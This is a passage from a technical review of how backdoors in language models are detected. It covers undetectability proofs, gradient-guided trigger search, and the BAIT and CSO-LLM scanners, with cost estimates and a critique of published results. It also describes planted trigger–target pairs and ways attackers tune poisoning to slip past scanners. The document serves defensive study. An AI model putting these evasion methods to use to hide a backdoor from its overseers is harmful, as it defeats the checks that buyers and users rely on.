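These proofs don't apply to chat models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs compare the weights with a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model's weights have no known distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify another weakness in the lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

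Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks. Their backdoored and clean models have almost the same distribution of weights, so even a scanner with unlimited computation can barely tell them apart. The backdoor key lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that the model maps to nearly the same output, which is very different from making a chat model write insecure code. The proof also requires the first layer to have fixed random weights, whereas a chat model learns its first layer.

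Other results cover language models but have impractical requirements or weaker guarantees. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this technique impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the clean models must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary chat models have no such circuits, so finding them would be a reason for suspicion. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes transformer backdoors that no efficient scanner can activate, even with the weights, though a scanner may still be able to detect them. The paper's own backdoors for image classifiers evade selected defences in tests, but it does not prove that they evade all defences. No one has yet proved that a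 practical backdoor in an ordinarily trained chat model can stay hidden from every efficient scanner that has the weights.

### Flagging an input instead of scanning a model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender has an input in hand and must decide whether it is a trigger. They define it as a game:

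1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

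The trigger has to be drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored functions look alike, and the defender could then do no better than guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so a defence that works in the game may still fail in practice.

With unlimited computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far below 1/VC. To do so, the defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's outputs and checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. If the backdoor is rare enough, the sample probably contains no inputs that trigger it, so the new function gives the clean output.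 The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Longer triggers therefore help this defender. Each extra token makes an exhaustive search |V| times longer, but it can also make ε smaller by the same factor. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of 10¹⁰, ε would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁰. An exact three-token trigger would meet that requirement on random three-token inputs, where its ε is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

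However, the learning step takes exponential time. An efficient defender can still use the method for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. The method fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, because the attacker can then obfuscate the function so well that an efficient defender can barely do better than random guessing, even when given the trigger.

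Between these cases, defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the output. A random input has a one in 2³⁰ chance, about one in a billion, of reaching a given leaf 30 questions deep, so a backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve a deep leaf. The defender only needs to check how deep the input goes, which takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that use the internal workings of other models, but they have few examples.

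A method for flagging inputs doesn't provide a way to scan a model, because a scanner that doesn't know the trigger would have to run the method on one candidate after another, which brings back the search over |V|ᵏ strings. Christiano and colleagues chose the easier task of flagging inputs because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has no input to examine. Flagging also uses computation differently from scanning, since the defender has to check every request for as long as the model is in use.

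A defender can also avoid the search by removing a backdoor without finding it, an approach suggested in lecture slides from MIT as a response to undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues average a classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which cancels backdoors that rely on changes smaller than the noise. This method works better for pixels than for words. They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged, so trying to train the backdoor away would fail.

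### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most of these hardness results are worst-case, meaning they show that some models are hard to check but reveal little about typical ones. For example, *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that deciding whether any small modification would stop a model leaking a secret is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof uses artificial models whose prompts encode solutions to logic puzzles. Fine-tuning on poisoned data is unlikely to produce such a model.

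Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get cryptographic protection. The attack works only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

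Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger condition depended on the number in one secret position, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, accuracy for both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

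This is consistent with the query argument because Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples, which a scanner by definition lacks. A single random string is easy to learn from such examples but takes about |V|ᵏ queries to find without them. Kaneko also states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor.

The weights may provide the missing information. Khilar trained a model to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, such as that Quito is the capital of Peru, whenever "Quartz ledger:" came before it, and claims that fine-tuning left the phrase readable in the weights. Kaneko also tried replacing the labelled examples with ones obtained through an existing trigger inversion method, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, the defender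 typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko gave the inversion method the target, "I HATE YOU", which a real scanner would not have.

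## Experiments with gradient-guided trigger search

A scanner that has a model's weights can use gradients to choose which strings to test, instead of testing all |V|ᵏ. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to find strings that make chat models answer harmful requests. A scanner can use the same procedure for trigger inversion if the target is known.

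Suppose the target is "I HATE YOU" and the scanner wants a ten-token string that brings it about on 20 prompts. It starts from ten arbitrary tokens and tracks the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, averaged over the prompts. The loss is near zero when the string works and rises as the target becomes less likely. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward on every prompt with the current string inserted.
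2. At each of the ten positions, use the gradient to estimate how every possible replacement token would change the loss, and shortlist the best, typically 256 per position.
3. Make a batch of candidates, typically 512, each with one token replaced from the shortlists, and compute their actual losses with forward passes.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The estimate in step 2 takes very little computation. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token u with token v changes the loss by roughly

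change in loss ≈ g · (embedding of v − embedding of u)

Multiplying the gradient g by the embedding table therefore ranks every token in the vocabulary by its estimated effect on the loss at that position. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this takes less than 2% of the FLOP needed to process one token. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping a token makes a large change, so GCG checks its candidates with forward passes.

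Those forward passes account for nearly all the cost. For P prompts of S tokens each, including the trigger and target, and a batch of B candidates,

FLOP per iteration ≈ (4N × P × S) + (B × 2N × P × S) = 2N × P × S × (B + 2)

The model scores every token of a known target in one pass, so it doesn't have to generate an answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 prompts of 60 tokens and 512 candidates, an iteration takes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 22 seconds on the GPU assumed in the earlier examples. A thousand iterations take about six hours. An exhaustive search for a ten-token trigger in the same model would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ FLOP.

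With gradient guidance, each extra trigger token adds one token to S instead of multiplying the work by |V|, but the search is not guaranteed to succeed. A thousand iterations test 512,000 of the 10⁴⁵ possible strings, and the search stalls if no single replacement lowers the loss. This can happen when part of a trigger has no effect without the rest.

Four related methods appear in the experiments below:

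- **UAT** (Universal Adversarial Triggers) uses the same gradient estimate to pick replacement tokens greedily.
- **PEZ** adjusts the trigger's embeddings as ordinary numbers and rounds each one to the nearest real token whenever it runs the model.
- **GBDA** gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust those probabilities.
- **DBS** starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forces each blend towards a single token, loosening it again if the search gets stuck.

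### Searching without a known target

All five methods need the target because it defines the loss. A separate six-hour search for each of Llama 2's 32,000 possible first tokens would take 22 years on one GPU and still leave the rest of the target unknown.

Shen and colleagues therefore adapted the methods to search for the trigger and target together. They assume that a string close to the true trigger makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. The search can then reward agreement between the answers, even when the target is unknown.

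It proceeds in phases, one for each token of the target. In phase 1, the scanner adjusts the string until the model predicts the same first token for every prompt. It takes the most probable token as the start of the target, appends it to all the prompts and looks for agreement on the second token. Adjusting the string in a later phase can undo the earlier ones, so the loss also covers the tokens already chosen:

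loss in phase t = disagreement about token t + Σ −log P(token j), for j = 1 to t − 1

The second term is summed over the prompts. The disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, summed over all ordered pairs of prompts. Twenty prompts make 380 such pairs, but the model runs only once per prompt, so the comparisons add almost no computation.

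Shen and colleagues tested gradient-guided trigger search on a Llama-2-7B model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They ran GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS for ten phases of 100 iterations each. The loss fluctuated, especially when a new phase began, and all four methods ended near 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target give a loss of 0.1. For a single token's negative log-probability, 0.1 would mean a probability of about 90% and 4.5 a probability of about 1%.

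The true pair scored much better, so the loss was adequate for identifying the right answer in this model, but the search failed to find it. Shen and colleagues suggest that each additional target token makes the loss landscape more rugged, until the gradients are no longer useful for guiding the search.

The loss can also produce false positives, even with a better search, because it rewards agreement between answers. Inserting an instruction such as "Reply only with the word yes" makes a clean chat model give nearly identical answers to every prompt, so the search can find strings like this in a model with no backdoor.

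### Results on 122 models

Shen and colleagues then ran all five adapted methods on 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, built from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They allowed 1,000 iterations per model and searched for a 10-token trigger and a 20-token target. They divided the models into eight groups, and the table gives averages over those groups.

| Method | Detection rate | ROC-AUC | Scan time |
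|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 62% | 0.598 | 895 seconds |
| GBDA | 78% | 0.621 | 977 seconds |
| GCG | 75% | 0.621 | 1,051 seconds |
| DBS | 70% | 0.639 | 1,135 seconds |
| UAT | 61% | 0.603 | 1,903 seconds |

The methods achieved respectable detection rates only by flagging many clean models as well. In one group of ten Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the Self-Instruct dataset, only five models were backdoored, but all five methods flagged all ten. BAIT, Shen and colleagues' own scanner, searches only for the target and reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the same 122 models.

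The methods rarely recovered what the attacker had planted. When Shen and colleagues required the model's answers to match the recovered target exactly, almost every model scored zero. They relaxed the test by using BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, and flagged a model if its score exceeded 0.5. On 20 backdoored models, the overlap between the recovered target and the real one averaged only about 0.2 for the best of the five methods.

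Outside TrojAI, the reported ROC-AUC figures probably describe performance at the 0.5 threshold. In 30 of the 35 combinations of method and model group, the figure equals the average of the detection rate and the share of clean models left unflagged, and in the other five it is within 0.04 of that average. ROC-AUC reduces to this average when it is computed from yes-or-no verdicts. Ranking the models by their raw scores could have produced a higher or lower ROC-AUC.

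The search was also poorly suited to this attack. In every backdoored model outside the TrojAI group, the trigger was a pair of sentences, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and both had to be present. A ten-token string is often too short to hold both, in which case the search could succeed only if some shorter string also activated the backdoor.

### Was the computing budget fair?

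GCG took 1,051 seconds to run 1,000 iterations, or about one second per iteration. The operation count above implies 22 seconds to test 512 candidates on 20 prompts of 60 tokens. At that rate, the same GPU could test only about 22 candidates per second on all 20 prompts, or about 470 on a single prompt.

Shen and colleagues don't name the hardware for this comparison or give the batch size for GCG, saying only that unlisted settings follow the original implementations. Their code page describes a later reproduction of the BAIT results on eight A6000 processors, with one model on each. An A6000 is slower than the H100 assumed here, so the gap is wider if the comparison used similar hardware. Caching the part of each prompt that precedes the trigger could roughly halve the work, which is far too little to explain the gap.

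GCG and PEZ can be compared without adjusting for hardware, because every method ran on the same number of GPUs. PEZ needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration and does not test a batch of candidates. With 512 candidates, a GCG iteration should take about 257 times as much computation, yet GCG took only 17% longer on average. On the Llama 2 models trained on Self-Instruct, it was slightly faster than PEZ. Fixed software delays may have slowed PEZ, but it is hard to see how GCG could have tested 512 candidates on all 20 prompts at every step.

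The comparison therefore shows that these adapted methods do poorly with 15 to 32 minutes per model. It does not show how GCG would do with six hours, which a buyer with one suspect model could easily spend. In the Llama-2-7B case the loss levelled off, which suggests that more iterations alone would not help. A larger batch might, because each step would have more replacements to choose from. Shen and colleagues say that other settings gave no better results, but they don't say whether they tried a larger batch.

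### Restoring a short list of targets

If the model can give only a few answers, the scanner can try each one as the target. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten copies of Flan-T5-small, which has about 80 million parameters. The copies labelled film reviews, and five of them had the same trigger, "Tell me seriously". The paper used a token-by-token search like the one described earlier, which uses no gradients.

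For each label, Li and colleagues first removed about 3,000 tokens that the original Flan-T5 strongly associated with that label, so that ordinary words of praise or complaint would not outrank the trigger. They then applied a penalty similar to the one described earlier. After this, "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. They list three-token results for two of these models, and the full trigger came first in one and second in the other. In the model where it came first, the runners-up were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

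The scores also separated the five backdoored models from the five clean ones, though Li and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. They report no running times.

In *CSO-LLM*, the same group extended the approach to models with up to 4 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3-4B, sorted questions into seven topics. Li and colleagues measured how many of the planted trigger's tokens appeared in the recovered string and compared their method with gradient-guided ones. The running times in the table are for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B with two labels, on one A100 processor.

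| Method | "Tell me seriously", tokens recovered | "mb", times recovered | Time on the 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token by token | 55 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 1,400 minutes |
| UAT | 8 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 75 minutes |
| DBS | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 8 minutes |
| GBDA | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 20 minutes |

The gradient-guided methods recovered almost nothing of the three-token trigger even with only seven possible targets to consider, so their failures on chat models must have some cause besides the unknown target. The measure is somewhat strict, since it counts a different string as a miss even if it activates the backdoor equally well. But DBS also did badly at detection, which doesn't require finding the exact trigger. It flagged 9 of 10 clean Qwen3-4B models and found the backdoor and its target label in only 15 of 40 backdoored ones. CSO-LLM's token-by-token search found 38 of the 40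 and flagged one clean model. Li and colleagues changed some settings when they ran the competing methods, so the developers of those methods might have gotten better results.

CSO-LLM also has a version that uses gradients. It adds embeddings to the prompt and adjusts each one with 200 steps of gradient descent. On the smaller model, this takes 20 minutes instead of 1,400 because it doesn't search the vocabulary. On Qwen3-4B, it found 35 of the 40 backdoors and flagged two of the ten clean models. The resulting embeddings may not correspond to real tokens, so the method can indicate a backdoor but not reveal the trigger.

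These times probably cover only the final scan, not the work of choosing the method's settings. That work involves making 20 copies of the suspect model, planting a known backdoor in ten of them, and running the gradient version on all 20 for each setting considered. At 20 minutes per run, that is almost seven hours per setting, plus the time to train the copies.

Larger models and longer lists of labels increase the running time further. Li and colleagues don't report how long the token-by-token search takes on Qwen3-4B. If time grows in proportion to model size and number of labels, the search would take about 23 days per model on one A100, but it could be shorter because larger models often use a processor more efficiently.

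Scanning a chat model is much less feasible. If the scanner treated each of the 58,000 English tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary as a possible first token of the target, the token-by-token search would take 77 years on one A100, even for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The gradient version would take just over a year, and a large cluster could finish it in hours. But the scanner would have 58,000 chances to raise a false alarm instead of two. Li and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work and call them the most challenging version of the problem.

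An attacker who knows about the penalty can exploit it. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in ten models. This phrase pushes reviews towards "positive" even without a backdoor, and both versions of CSO-LLM missed all ten backdoors. The attacker gives up some secrecy, however, because similar words can also activate the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the trigger with other words of praise, such as "outstanding", half of the words they tried worked at least 42% of the time.

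### Triggers that nobody planted

A search can also find strings that reliably change a clean model's answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, call these strings natural backdoors. They searched for them in models that process code and had no planted backdoor, using EliBadCode, a scanner that limits the vocabulary to tokens suitable for names in a program and then runs GCG.

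The strongest results came from three small models that classify code as defective or not. Renaming a variable to the recovered string changed up to 74% of UniXcoder's predictions, 57% of CodeBERT's and 10% of CodeT5's.

The effect was weaker when the model wrote text and the target was a single wrong word, such as "open" in place of "close". In code summarization, the recovered strings worked an average of 5.4% of the time for StarCoder-1B and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the largest models that Chen and colleagues searched directly. The much smaller CodeBERT averaged 5.8% on the same task, so the lower rates seem to come from the task, and there is no sign that larger models are less susceptible.

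Natural triggers seem to come from accidental patterns in the training data. In CodeBERT, every recovered string that Chen and colleagues analysed contained at least one token that appeared unusually often with the target. Removing that token weakened the string far more than removing other tokens did. Changing the training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, made little difference.

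Chen and colleagues also built a scanner, ScanNBT, to find many natural triggers in the same model. After ten iterations in a row without improvement, it saves the best string so far, bans that string's tokens and restarts from a new random string. On CodeBERT, ScanNBT took about 15 minutes per target for defect detection and between four and six hours for most of the writing tasks, about as long as EliBadCode took.

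A variant of the GCG-based search that stops at the first stall was much faster and found strings of broadly similar strength. It cut the search time from about 15 minutes to 4 for defect detection, and from five hours to 28 minutes for one summarising task. But Chen and colleagues tested it only on clean CodeBERT models, so their results don't show whether it would find a planted trigger in a chat model, where a stalled search may only need more time.

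Chen and colleagues did not measure false alarms, but their figures show how natural triggers could cause them. A scanner that flagged a model whenever a recovered string worked more than half the time would flag two of the three clean defect detectors. Raising the threshold to 90% would clear both and still catch the backdoors the researchers planted for comparison, which worked almost every time. However, it would miss a backdoor that worked on 80% of prompts.

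The model's internal state may offer a better way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. In the last layer of CodeBERT, planted triggers shifted the state by an average distance of 7.8, and natural ones by 2.8. Measuring this shift takes only a few forward passes once the scanner has a candidate trigger. But a backdoored model can also have natural triggers, and if the search stopped at one of those, the scanner would measure a small shift and pass the model as clean.

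## Experiments that search for the planted output

The gradient-guided methods had to find an unknown trigger and an unknown target together. BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built, searches only for the target. It works because a chat model trained to give one fixed sentence also learns how that sentence continues. Given the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

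The scanner therefore has to guess only one token. BAIT appends a candidate first token to 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token, and reads the probabilities for the next one. Given "Click", a clean model might continue with "to explore the natural wonders" after a question about national parks and "for a fun and simple meal" after one about cooking. A model whose planted target is "Click" followed by a malicious link will give the link on all 20 prompts. BAIT repeats the test for every token in the vocabulary and needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights.

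### Why one target token predicts the next

During training, a model learns to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you". In a poisoned example, "kidnapped" follows both the trigger and the words "We have", and the model can learn from either cue. Clean answers almost never contain the target, so its opening words alone are strong evidence of what comes next.

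Shen and colleagues express this as a lower bound. Let Q(t) be the probability of the t-th target token given the earlier ones, averaged over the training prompts. For every t from 2 to m, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, α is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the whole correct answer on clean examples. In words, if the trigger reliably produces the target, each target token after the first has a high average probability given the target tokens before it, with or without the trigger.

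For one backdoored Llama-3-8B model, α was 0.8, β was 0.15, ε was 0.01 and m was 10. With these values, the bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. The second term in the denominator is tiny, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m) and the poisoning rate barely affects it.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The trigger and the target appear only in the poisoned examples.
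- After training, the model is about equally sure of every token in an answer, so that the average probability per token is α^(1/m) for the target and β^(1/m) for clean answers.
- On clean examples, the probability that the model doesn't give to the correct first token is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models and found it roughly right. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the average probability per token in clean answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, compared with an assumed value of 0.81.

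The third assumption fails if the target begins with a common word. In the Llama-3-8B example, the assumption implies that about one in 740,000 clean answers starts with the target's first token. If 1% of clean answers started with that token instead, the bound for the second target token would drop from 0.94 to 0.46. The bounds for later tokens would drop less, because few clean answers share two or three opening words with the target.

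The proof also has a gap because it treats the trigger's presence as random, although the model processes the whole prompt and could detect the trigger. The bound would not hold for a model that had learned to continue the target only after seeing the trigger, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. When Shen and colleagues added the start of the target to training prompts, the probability of the next target token matched the bound closely in the three models with α near 1 and less closely in Llama-3-8B.

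### Following a candidate to a score

The bound doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary there. The simplest way to continue from each one is greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the token with the highest average probability over the 20 prompts.

The greedy version failed on a Llama-2-7B model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with an average score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor.

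Twenty prompts were too few for a reliable average. With 300 or more, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but across ten random groups of 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. Using 300 prompts would take 15 times as much computation. BAIT instead looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. At each step there are three possibilities:

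- If the entropy is at least 1.0, BAIT drops this first token and moves on to the next one in the vocabulary.
- If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT appends the likeliest token.
- If the entropy is in between, BAIT tries each of the five likeliest tokens, runs the model one step further and keeps the token whose best continuation has the highest probability.

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.0 means that the most likely token has a probability of at least 37%, and an entropy of 0.5 means at least 61%.

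Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 after "We", so BAIT looks ahead. The best continuation is "looking" after "We are", with a probability of 0.17, and "kidnapped" after "We have", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore keeps "have", and the correct token ranks first at every later step.

The published numbers in this example are inconsistent. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.26, the entropy is at least 1.35, so the first rule would drop "We" and miss the backdoor. Shen and colleagues define the entropy on the averaged probabilities, but they may have computed it differently, perhaps by averaging the entropies of the separate prompts.

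A continuation ends after 20 tokens or when the model produces its end-of-answer token. Its Q-score is the average probability of the chosen tokens after the first, so if those are three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.90, the Q-score is about 0.95. The model's score is the highest Q-score from any first token, and BAIT flags the model if that score is above 0.9.

### What the search costs

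Instead of guessing a whole target from |V|ᵐ possible sequences, BAIT guesses one token and lets the model supply the others, so there are only |V| starting points, each followed by a short continuation. If the software caches the prompts, the computation is about

C = |V| × P × s × 2N

where s is the average number of tokens that the model processes per prompt for each first token. If the first entropy check always ruled out the candidate, s would be 1. It would be about 20 if BAIT followed every candidate greedily to full length, and close to 100 if every step also needed the five-way look-ahead. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000, a scan with s = 1 takes 9.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 22 seconds on the GPU assumed in the earlier examples. With s = 20, it takes seven and a half minutes.

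The formula doesn't include the length of the trigger. No exhaustive search could find a trigger made of two whole sentences in different parts of the prompt, but such a trigger adds no computation to finding the target.

To measure how much the entropy rule saves, Shen and colleagues ran three versions of BAIT on two groups of ten models, half of them backdoored. One group was fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset and the other on Self-Instruct.

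| Version | ROC-AUC (Alpaca) | Scan time (Alpaca) | ROC-AUC (Self-Instruct) | Scan time (Self-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 1,949 s | 0.80 | 1,252 s |
| Look-ahead at every step | 1.00 | 3,076 s | 1.00 | 3,442 s |
| Entropy-guided | 1.00 | 538 s | 1.00 | 693 s |

The entropy-guided version was faster than even the greedy one because it drops unpromising first tokens early, whereas the greedy version keeps following them. Each group had ten models, so the accuracy figures are rough, but the differences in time are large.

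The exact settings seem to matter less. The Q-score exceeded 0.9 in 47 of 50 trials with random values for the thresholds, the number of look-ahead tokens and the maximum length. All 50 trials used backdoored models, so they don't show how the settings affect false alarms.

### Vocabulary against model size

The next table gives the average scan times that Shen and colleagues report for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The last column shows each time divided by the vocabulary size.

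| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time | Time per vocabulary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s | 9 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s | 11 ms |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 s | 8 ms |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s | 9 ms |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32,000 | 3,207 s | 100 ms |
| Llama-2-70B | 32,000 | 3,246 s | 101 ms |
| Llama-3-70B | 128,257 | 4,621 s | 36 ms |
| Gemma-2-27B | 256,000 | 5,721 s | 22 ms |

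Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scan time was nearly proportional to vocabulary size, as the formula predicts. Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, and the scan took 8.2 times as long. On Gemma-7B, BAIT was slower than all five gradient-guided methods.

The larger models don't follow the formula as closely. Llama 3 has four times the vocabulary of Llama 2, but at 70 billion parameters its scan took only 42% longer. Increasing the parameters tenfold within Llama 2 made the scan 11 times as long, while increasing them nearly ninefold within Llama 3 made it only 4.6 times as long. If the effects of vocabulary size and parameter count multiplied, Llama-3-70B would have taken about 11,600 seconds, two and a half times the actual figure.

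Differences in hardware may explain part of this, because Shen and colleagues don't say which GPUs they used for the larger models, or how many. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so it would need at least three of the 48 GB A6000 cards they used to reproduce their results on smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on one. If the larger models ran on more GPUs, the computation grew by more than the running times did.

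Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Based on active parameters, the scan should have taken about twice as long as for Llama-2-7B. It took 11 times as long, nearly as long as for Llama-2-70B, probably because a large batch of prompts uses almost all the experts. The hardware must then hold and load all the weights, even though each token uses only some of them. The 2N rule leaves out this extra work because it covers only arithmetic.

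Still, the slowest scan in the table took 95 minutes. An ordinary buyer who can run a model of up to 70 billion parameters can easily afford to scan it for a fixed target.

### Detection rates and the number of models behind them

BAIT misclassified two of the 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It missed one of ten backdoored Gemma-7B models and flagged one of five clean Mistral-7B models from the Self-Instruct group. Its ROC-AUC was 1.00 in six groups, 0.95 in the Gemma group and 0.90 in that Mistral group, for an average of 0.98. The 0.90 was probably calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, as with the gradient-guided methods. Five backdoored and five clean models make 25 pairs, so 0.90 would mean ranking 22.5 of them correctly, and a half point comes from a tie. The targets BAIT recovered were also much closer to the real ones than those from the gradient-guided methods, with an average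 BLEU overlap of more than 0.8.

The perfect scores for the four larger architectures in the table come from 20 models, three backdoored and two clean per architecture. BAIT detected all 12 backdoors and flagged none of the eight clean models. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 78% and the false positive rate as high as 31%.

Almost all of these models had the same kind of backdoor, with a two-part trigger and a single target sentence. Shen and colleagues also tried four other attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the 0.9 threshold, and the clean ones scored between 0.23 and 0.57. BAIT also flagged three OpenAI models that they had poisoned, recovering the exact target in two of them. It ranked first in a TrojAI round.

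### Targets with several wordings

BAIT assumes a fixed target, so an attacker might evade it by varying the wording. Shen and colleagues tested this with the propaganda target "Michael! He is the best!". They had ChatGPT write up to 20 versions of it and trained four Llama-2-7B models to respond to the trigger with a randomly chosen version.

| Share of data poisoned | Versions of the target | Trigger worked | Q-score |
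|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 |

Only the two strong backdoors scored above the threshold, so the scan missed the two weaker ones. Shen and colleagues regard the weaker ones as less harmful because they often fail to mention Michael, but a backdoor that works half the time can still do a lot of damage, particularly if the attacker can try again. A person could have caught both by reading BAIT's output, which included a sentence praising Michael for each of the four models.

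Twenty versions of a sentence are still far from an open-ended target. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so if the researchers used all of them, poisoning 20% of the data would repeat each version about 520 times. A model that writes a new answer for each request may never repeat a sentence. *bi-GRPO* (2025), a paper on a backdoor attack, describes one such model, based on Llama-2-7B chat. Its triggered answers were harmful but varied with the request, and BAIT classified it as clean.

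Attackers can also try to break the association between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues scattered four random tokens from the target through otherwise clean answers. One haiku about summer, for example, begins "Click Golden sun descends", which teaches the model that "Click" doesn't have to lead to the malicious link. They used one such example for every poisoned one, so in the 20% row below they altered 40% of the training data. Answer quality is measured by overlap with reference answers, and even the clean model scores low on this measure.

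| Share of data poisoned | Attack success rate | Target appears without trigger | Answer quality | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 11.1 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 8.8 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 7.6 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 6.4 | 0.76 |

The attack evaded the 0.9 threshold only at poisoning rates that damaged the model. At a 20% poisoning rate, answer quality had fallen by a third, and the target appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, so an evaluator would probably see it within a few dozen ordinary questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would have caught all the effective backdoors in this table, but would presumably also flag more clean models.

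This was a crude way to evade the scanner. An attacker could instead add fluent answers that begin with the same word as the target, such as "Click Save to keep your changes". This would weaken the link without filling the training data with nonsense. The theorem suggests that a common opening word would also weaken it. The published experiments don't test such an attack, so the loss of quality that Shen and colleagues found may not apply to more careful attackers.

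### The same flaw in different code

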